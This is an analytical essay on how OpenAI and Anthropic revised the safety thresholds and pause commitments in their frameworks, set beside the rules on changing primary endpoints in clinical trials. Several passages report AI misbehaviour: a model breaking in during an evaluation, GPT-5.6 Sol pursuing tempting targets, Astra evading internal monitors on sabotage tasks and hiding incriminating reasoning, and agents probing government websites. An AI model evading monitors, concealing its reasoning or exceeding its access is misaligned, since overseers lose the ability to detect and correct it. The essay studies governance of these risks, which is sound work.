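| 2025 text | Halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
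| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI paused work that did not meet new controls, and other work continued | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and restricted access to advanced cyber abilities |

Under the 2023 rule, Astra's rating would have had to fall two levels with its safeguards on, from "critical" to "medium", before release. Nobody can say whether it would have, because OpenAI no longer rates models with their safeguards on.

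### How much the rule held OpenAI back

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release because of the Critical finding. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. According to Fortune, this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

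OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, although the figure varied widely between tasks. If the system detected a probable violation of a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

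The safeguards also affected customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI probably would not have accepted these restrictions on its product if it regarded its framework as a formality.

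Some of these changes would probably have happened without the framework. OpenAI had just suffered a public failure and needed better isolation and monitoring whatever rating it gave Astra. It tied only some of that summer's measures directly to the Critical finding, though these were substantial: the strictest security for Astra, monitoring whenever the model used tools, and the pause in work that didn't comply. The restricted access on release also addressed the kind of misuse that Critical describes.

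OpenAI later paused training for a reason unrelated to any test result. On 25 September, three weeks after Astra's release, it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it halted training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The incidents happened before Astra's release, so they don't show that the safeguards OpenAI approved on 1 September had failed. The pause does suggest that OpenAI will stop work for reasons outside its framework, and that accidents have been at least as effective as thresholds in making it stop.

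Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the trigger more loosely than the framework does. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he said OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" its progress on safety and alignment. Relying on judgement in this way lets a company respond to dangers its tests were not designed to detect, but it also leaves outsiders with no test result to cite if the company decides not to act.

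### The missing Critical standard

The decision to release Astra depended on whether its safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI had no published standard for judging that and had not said in advance what test result would block the release. It did report a good deal of evidence. For example, it built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never did.

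Monitoring is an example of why this matters. In the 2025 appendix, OpenAI suggests testing its oversight of a High model by deliberately creating or imitating an agent that misbehaves and checking that the monitors catch a large share of the harmful actions. When OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

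The safeguards may still have been adequate. The appendix is illustrative, OpenAI may rely on several kinds of protection together, and Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. Astra evaded monitors mainly when researchers told it to. But a Critical standard could have specified how often monitors must catch a model that is trying to avoid them, and readers could then have compared Astra's results with it.

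OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but had not done so. That May, it had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Its section on mitigations allows continued development when OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't set out what a Critical model's safeguards must achieve. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

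On 18 August, when Astra was already under the strictest controls, OpenAI still described the revision of the Preparedness Framework as future work. It wanted an approach that would cover training as well as deployment. It released Astra 16 days later under the unrevised framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework or a Critical standard by early December 2026. The nearest thing is its November account of how it manages risk during research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A Critical standard could include a measurable requirement like the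 35-second limit, but OpenAI presented these measures as an explanation of its practices and did not add them to the framework.

OpenAI could have published an interim standard before the release and improved it later. It had reasons to take time, since it learned a lot from the summer's incidents and rules written in a hurry that August might have been poor. Some security details would also help attackers, but the company can keep its methods private and still state the results it expects, such as the share of misuse attempts that a model must refuse. Because of the delay, OpenAI has now taken a Critical model through development and release by deciding case by case what was sufficient, and the next team to face the question will have that decision as a precedent.

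In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards across the industry. Developers would have to show at each new capability threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

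## Keeping the test but changing what a bad result requires

OpenAI released Astra without a published standard for what a Critical model's safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic had a similar gap in its Responsible Scaling Policy, having promised strong safeguards for future models before working out how to provide them. Under the policy as rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic still assesses whether its models have reached dangerous levels of ability, but it now has to do much less after a bad result.

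### The original rule

Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous content and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic defined these in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to specify them as it learned more.

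Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, called the policy "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause, because Anthropic couldn't go ahead with a model without the required safeguards.

A footnote weakened this promise. Williams and Freund found that in 2023 Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

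The rule did affect what Anthropic built. The company says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and it switched on those safeguards in May 2025 even though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic was able to meet ASL-3 without holding a model back for long, so its compliance doesn't show whether it would accept a serious delay.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

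Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now among the industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

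The main parts differ in whether they can hold up a release:

| Part of version 3.0 | What Anthropic must do | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide recommendations | Promote them | No |
| Company plan for chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Not stated |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Publish safety goals and grade its own progress | No |
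| Risk Reports | Publish one every three to six months | Only if executives, or in some cases the board, decide that it should |
| External review | Get an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information | No |
| Commitments related to competitors | Meet a safety standard that depends on what rivals are doing | Yes, in two situations |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and decide how to respond. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the same risk, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees choose some of the directors. Anthropic doesn't have to publish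 a Risk Report before each release. It asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, but it doesn't have to wait for their comments.

Anthropic firmly commits to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could greatly speed up AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, and it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
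- **All its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

In a third situation, where a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay.

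These conditions leave out what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead. A single careless rival also rules out the second situation.

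Uncertainty now also counts in favour of going ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and it has no duty to delay without strong evidence. Earlier, it had added ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger.

A biological weapons result can't trigger either commitment, because "highly capable" refers only to AI research. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but Williams and Freund point out that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep them. They also note that the new version no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons or mentions cyber operations, and that Anthropic didn't explain why.

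### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that they are safe, but passing those tests doesn't show that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

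This is a good reason to distrust a simple pass mark, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could still hold it back until it has adequate safeguards.

The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the US government has put more weight on competitiveness and growth. The third reason is that a single company may be unable to meet some of the higher standards. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". A developer that promised to wait for that level might wait for years while less careful companies carried on.

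Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. It says it didn't because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A loose definition would also have been harder for outsiders to notice, so Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change openly.

But none of the three reasons shows that the hazard is minor or that other protections now cover it. Anthropic argues that the downsides of stopping alone would outweigh the benefits. That may be true, but a change made for that reason is hard to count as legitimate scoping. Whether it's erosion depends largely on whether Anthropic would have paused under the old rule, and Williams and Freund already thought that unlikely.

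Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that an unworkable rule puts pressure on staff to find that models are safe. Events just before the rewrite give this argument some support. The old policy's AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed this threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that it had relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

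The timing also supports a less generous reading, since Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold just as its models were getting close to it. The practical loss was fairly small, though. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold, and the new Risk Reports cover similar risks.

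### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The changes most relevant to delays and oversight were:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
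| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research; limited who inside Anthropic must see unredacted Risk Reports |

Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases its commitments don't cover. It called this a clarification, which seems right, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing. The statement indicates Anthropic's attitude but makes no commitment that readers could hold the company to.

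Version 3.3 seems to raise the level of ability a model needs to cross the weapons threshold, but it lowers how damaging the weapon must be. Before, a model had to "significantly help" an expert team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Now it has to replace one of the few hundred specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapon only has to be comparable to COVID-19. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy is to apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses of the model, but it does not promise to delay.

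The research threshold matters more, because it defines the "highly capable" models that can trigger a delay. In version 3.0, it applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. In version 3.1, it is instead met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress as a whole is going twice as fast as it would without much help from AI.

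In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apparently the latest version, progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. To see the difference, suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability. Research has since become harder, so models would now gain only 5 points a year without AI help, but with it they gain 10.

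- Under version 3.1, the pace is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 times what it would be without AI, which is enough.
- Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also compare it with the earlier pace, and 10 ÷ 10 = 1. It would need 20 points a year.

Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI which only offsets a slowdown is little evidence of that. This is a sensible reason that doesn't depend on any test result. Anthropic also made a less obvious change. In version 3.1, it was enough that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while in version 3.4 this has to seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic made them when it was already close to meeting it.

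### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

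On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Karnofsky can fairly cite this as evidence for his argument. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold before it was clear that its current models did, which a company under pressure to find its models safe would be unlikely to do. The declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it once would have. Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing the model. Under version 3.4, that level of security is only an industry recommendation.

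Anthropic does have some duties at the threshold. It plans ambitious research on security, detailed records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testers who are better at breaking its safeguards than the outside testers it pays. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had already finished part of this work, building such a testing system for its biological weapons safeguards by 6 October, almost three months early. This supports the idea that achievable public goals can speed up safety work, although Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

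It's less clear whether the commitments to delay now apply. They concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the research threshold. But since version 3.1, the threshold has partly described the overall pace of progress. Anthropic says it has met the threshold, yet the day before the filing it said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. So Anthropic might have met the threshold without having any model that counts as highly capable. The clause about being ahead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but Zinner notes that the filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them.

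On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

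These are real sacrifices, and they count against the claim that Anthropic dropped its implied pause so that it would never have to slow down. But Anthropic described the steps as voluntary and didn't say that its policy required them, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. If Anthropic hadn't slowed down, outsiders would have struggled to show that it had broken a rule.

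### The dispute over the dropped pause

Many readers had taken the old promise to pause as unconditional and felt misled when Anthropic presented it as something weaker. A footnote did contain an exception, but Anthropic had put the promise at the front of the document, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. The critics have the stronger case, because even someone who had read the footnote would have expected Anthropic to stop unless it could point to a rival that had gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic can go ahead unless it finds strong evidence about its rivals that requires it to wait.

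Some critics think Anthropic's wider strategy is the problem. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and encourages others to do the same. He considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the race.

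Anthropic's strongest evidence for its strategy is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. But the same influence could lead rivals to weaken their commitments as Anthropic has. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to do so without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

Amodei answers part of the criticism in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he now argues for slowing down. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't say what evidence would convince him, so this is more a statement of intent than a condition anyone could check.

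He also proposes laws that would limit the pace of development and require risk assessments and outside testing. This partly answers another of Williams and Freund's complaints. They argued that if Anthropic can't safely stop alone, it should be pushing harder for rules that bind everyone.

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive. They argue that Anthropic had three choices: keep the pause and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and say so. They think the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, so they prefer the third.

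However, Anthropic could have replaced the open-ended pause with a promise of a shorter one, such as a six-week delay whenever it met a threshold. The delay it chose in November suggests that this was feasible. Williams and Freund themselves suggest minimum staffing or spending for Anthropic's safety goals, or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. None of these depends on what rivals do, so the argument about falling behind hardly applies to them.

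They do see real gains in the new policy. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It now reports on some models it uses only internally, and it must say when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if it goes ahead. But they compare the policy to "grading its own homework", because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

METR's work in November showed both the value and the limits of outside review. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the threshold had been crossed, which would have been hard for someone who had read only the public report. But METR also disclosed, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also published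 almost four months after the date it was assessing, too late to affect any decision Anthropic made in July.

### When a rival goes first

Anthropic isn't the only developer whose safeguards depend on its competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework for cases where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its own requirements in that area if it meets three conditions:

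- It judges that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

A decent argument for this is that blocking dangerous help in OpenAI's model protects fewer people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. The public acknowledgement also means OpenAI can't use the clause silently.

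The third condition is weaker than it sounds, because it sets only a relative minimum. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep very few and still be more protective. If every company had such a clause, the rest could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but several changes that each look minor can still add up.

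Meta's first framework, published in February 2025 and since replaced by its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, made the comparison part of the threshold. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce that risk. The result could therefore change once a rival's available model could enable the same attack, even if Meta's model and tests stayed the same. OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering its safeguards, but a company with a threshold like Meta's may have nothing to announce, because its model never crosses the threshold.

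The clauses compare as follows:

| Policy | What has to be true of rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One is causing an extreme emergency | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | One has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | One has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on three conditions |
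| Meta, 2025 | One already makes the same attack possible | Meta's model may no longer count as critical |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | All are well behind, or all are careful | Anthropic must delay until it meets a safety standard |

In all the earlier clauses, a careless rival gives the company a reason to relax a rule that otherwise applies. In Anthropic's 2026 policy, the strict rule doesn't apply until the company has good evidence about its rivals. This is much harder to check from outside than OpenAI's version, because OpenAI has to announce that it is making an exception, whereas outsiders have to notice for themselves that Anthropic's strict rule doesn't yet apply.

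### A security change eight days before a release

Anthropic had also changed what a result required just before the requirement first applied. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

The standard sets out which kinds of attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. It called this "a minor revision" and explained it in its change log.

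Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that anyone could copy was more likely to lead to this than theft, and that few employees could steal the model. For automated AI research, it said the main danger was sabotage by the AI system, which doesn't require theft.

These reasons don't depend on a test score, and a company with limited security staff can reasonably concentrate on the likelier threats. But the first argument overlooks how much harm one thief could do. A single employee who stole the weights and published them would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, so having few possible thieves makes theft less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic can often block a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't recall published weights.

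The timing makes the change harder to trust. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic would have needed protection against some of these insiders before it could say it met ASL-3. The change log doesn't record whether it already had that protection. Without it, the old rule would have required a delay, but if Anthropic did have it, the release didn't depend on the change, which could have waited until afterwards. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing an assessment against both versions of the standard, much as OpenAI later did when it ran its old and new biology tests on Astra.

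On 31 March, less than two months before the release, Anthropic had also dropped a related promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. That is a fair point about the thresholds, but the old promise would have forced Anthropic to define its ASL-4 tests around the time it released its first ASL-3 model, nine months before it gave up on defining ASL-4 safeguards in advance.

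Anthropic still considers insiders a risk. In version 3.0, it recommends that developers at the automated research threshold make sure that even malicious employees with the highest level of access can't use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has now met that threshold. It plans to log its AI development and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, but full protection against them is among the recommendations it won't commit to following alone.

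## Changing the deciding outcome in clinical trials and drug approval

Outsiders had trouble judging Anthropic's late change to its security standard, and they have similar trouble when medical researchers change the outcome that decides whether a drug works. Medical researchers have had decades to develop rules for such changes, and several studies have measured how well they follow the rules.

A drug company has to prove that its product works, so a trial without a valid result blocks approval. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually release a model unless a test gives a worrying result, so dropping a test makes release easier.

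### Why a trial names its deciding outcome in advance

A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, hospital admissions and blood pressure. Before it starts, the researchers usually choose one of these as the primary endpoint, which decides whether the trial has succeeded. The rest are secondary endpoints, which are a little like reported evaluations. Researchers publish the results, but a good result on one doesn't normally make up for failure on the primary endpoint.

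ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline written for regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, recommends that a trial generally have only one primary endpoint. It also recommends that researchers define this endpoint precisely in the protocol, the trial's written plan, and explain why they chose it.

This rule can keep regulators from approving a beneficial use of a drug. In the Physicians' Health Study, a large trial of aspirin, early data suggested that the drug prevented heart attacks but wouldn't reduce total deaths, the primary endpoint. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because the researchers hadn't named that outcome in advance.

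The reason for being so strict is that a useless drug will sometimes look good by luck. By the usual standard, it has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat a placebo on any one outcome. If the researchers can look at the results before deciding which outcome counts, its chances improve quickly:

| Outcomes to choose from | False success in one trial | False success in both of two trials |
|---|---|---|
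| 1 | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 39.7% | 15.8% |

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent and that the researchers can pick a different one in each trial. Outcomes in the same patients tend to be correlated, so the real risk is lower. But the table shows how much protection a free choice of outcome can remove. With 20 outcomes to choose from, a useless drug is about six times as likely to "succeed" in two trials as in a single trial with one named outcome.

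If a protocol defines its endpoint vaguely, researchers can also try several versions of it. Evans gives the example of a trial whose protocol names "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells, as the endpoint after 24 weeks of treatment. That could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling of the count, or a rise of at least 50 cells.

ICH allows several primary endpoints, but the researchers must say beforehand whether success requires a good result on at least one, some minimum number, or all of them. OpenAI has not published such a rule for its biology tests.

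### When researchers can change the endpoint

Evans thinks changes to a primary endpoint should be uncommon, but he doesn't want to forbid them. Another trial may answer the original question, or scientists may find a better way to measure the disease, and it would be a waste of the patients' participation to carry on regardless. His main condition is that the trial's own results must play no part in the decision. To check this, he suggests asking:

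- Where did the new information come from? A source outside the trial is more credible.
- Has anyone looked at interim results for the endpoint, or for anything related to it?
- Who is making the decision, and what do they know about the results?

Evans considers the last of these the most important. The company paying for the trial may be the wrong party to decide. The doctors running it may be too, because they can form an impression of how patients are doing without seeing any analysis. Even the committee that monitors the data may know too much. He therefore suggests asking outside experts who have seen no data from the trial.

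ICH says that redefining the primary endpoint after unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received the drug, will "almost always be unacceptable", because it is hard to tell how much bias the change introduces.

Evans also asks researchers to amend the protocol, the analysis plan and the trial's entry in a public register. The published article should then explain what changed, why, and who decided. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the latest guide to reporting trials, also calls for authors to report important changes and the reasons for them.

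The Post-CABG trial compared two cholesterol-lowering treatments in people who had had heart bypass surgery, using scans at the start and again five years later. The researchers began without a primary endpoint and chose one during those five years, before any final scans existed. This was unusual, and Evans doesn't generally recommend it, but it met the main condition because the choice was independent of the results.

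*The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* describes an endpoint change in ACTIV-5, a trial of COVID-19 treatments. New data from outside the trial led the researchers to stop judging one drug by patients' condition on day 8 and to judge it by whether patients died or needed a ventilator, which regulators would find more persuasive. The article says that staff who make such a change must not know how the treatment groups compare.

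CAPRICORN, a trial of the drug carvedilol after heart attacks, is a harder case because the trial's own data prompted the change. The primary endpoint was death from any cause, but the monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to give a clear answer. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes how the steering committee added a second primary endpoint, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems. The committee split the usual 5% allowance for false positives, assigning 4.5% to the new endpoint and 0.5% to death alone.

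Deaths fell, with a p-value of 0.03, which would have counted as success under the original rule but missed the new, much stricter threshold. The combined endpoint showed no clear benefit. Because the change turned a success into a failure, it is hard to accuse the researchers of picking a convenient endpoint. The FDA later approved carvedilol for these patients anyway.

A change that follows the rules can also look suspicious. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* criticises the researchers behind a seven-year heart trial for registering a broader primary endpoint 11 months before the trial's expected end. The 2012 protocol had allowed an independent panel to broaden the endpoint if too few patients had heart attacks or died, but the full protocol did not appear on the public register until February 2018, a month after the change. The trial found no significant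 benefit on either the old or the new endpoint. The researchers could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the protocol earlier.

AI developers can't copy all of this, because their staff know how the previous model scored and can usually guess that the next one will be more capable. But a developer can choose its tests and thresholds before anyone runs them on the new model, or leave the choice to people who haven't seen the scores. OpenAI partly did this with its new Critical biology tests.

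### How often researchers switch outcomes

Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from the planned ones without saying so. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for it in 102 published trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 (*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, 2004). They had the original protocols, which most readers of the articles would never have seen.

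Of these trials, 82 defined a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, and in 51 of them (62%) the two documents had major differences. Some researchers had demoted or omitted a planned primary outcome, while others had promoted a secondary outcome or introduced a new one. None acknowledged the change in their articles. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied said no, although the documents clearly showed that they had.

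The evidence that these researchers were hiding failures is mixed. The discrepancies favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14. In the other 21, they went both ways or their direction was unclear. Chan and colleagues found stronger evidence of bias in how fully researchers reported their results. The odds that an article gave full data on a measure of benefit were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant. The typical trial measured about 20 such outcomes (bottom row of the table above), so researchers had many to choose from.

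Chan and colleagues could rarely find out why an outcome had changed. Some changes may have had good scientific reasons, and some protocols were badly written. The trials are also old, and most predate public registers.

Registers and reporting rules didn't put an end to undeclared outcome changes. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They accepted any change that the article declared. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy, and the average article added more than five new outcomes without declaring them.

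The 58 trials may not have been as bad as they sound. Goldacre and colleagues counted 756 discrepancies, but only 23 involved a primary outcome that the trial's researchers had named in advance. The rest were missing secondary outcomes or undeclared additions. Goldacre's team also did not judge the trial researchers' motives or whether the switches could harm patients, so their count doesn't show how many of the trials reached the wrong conclusion.

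Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that naming outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", since a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. That's true, but the reporting rules already allow researchers to change an outcome if they disclose the change.

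*The New England Journal of Medicine* also argued that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the register. Goldacre and colleagues found that this comparison took between one and seven hours per trial, and that only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. The same problem applies to AI safety frameworks, since few readers will compare two versions line by line.

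Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined whether naming outcomes publicly changes what trials report. They looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, none of the researchers had registered their trials in advance, and 17 of the 30 trials (57%) reported a benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000 onwards, all the researchers had registered their trials before publication, and only 2 of the 25 trials (8%) reported a benefit.

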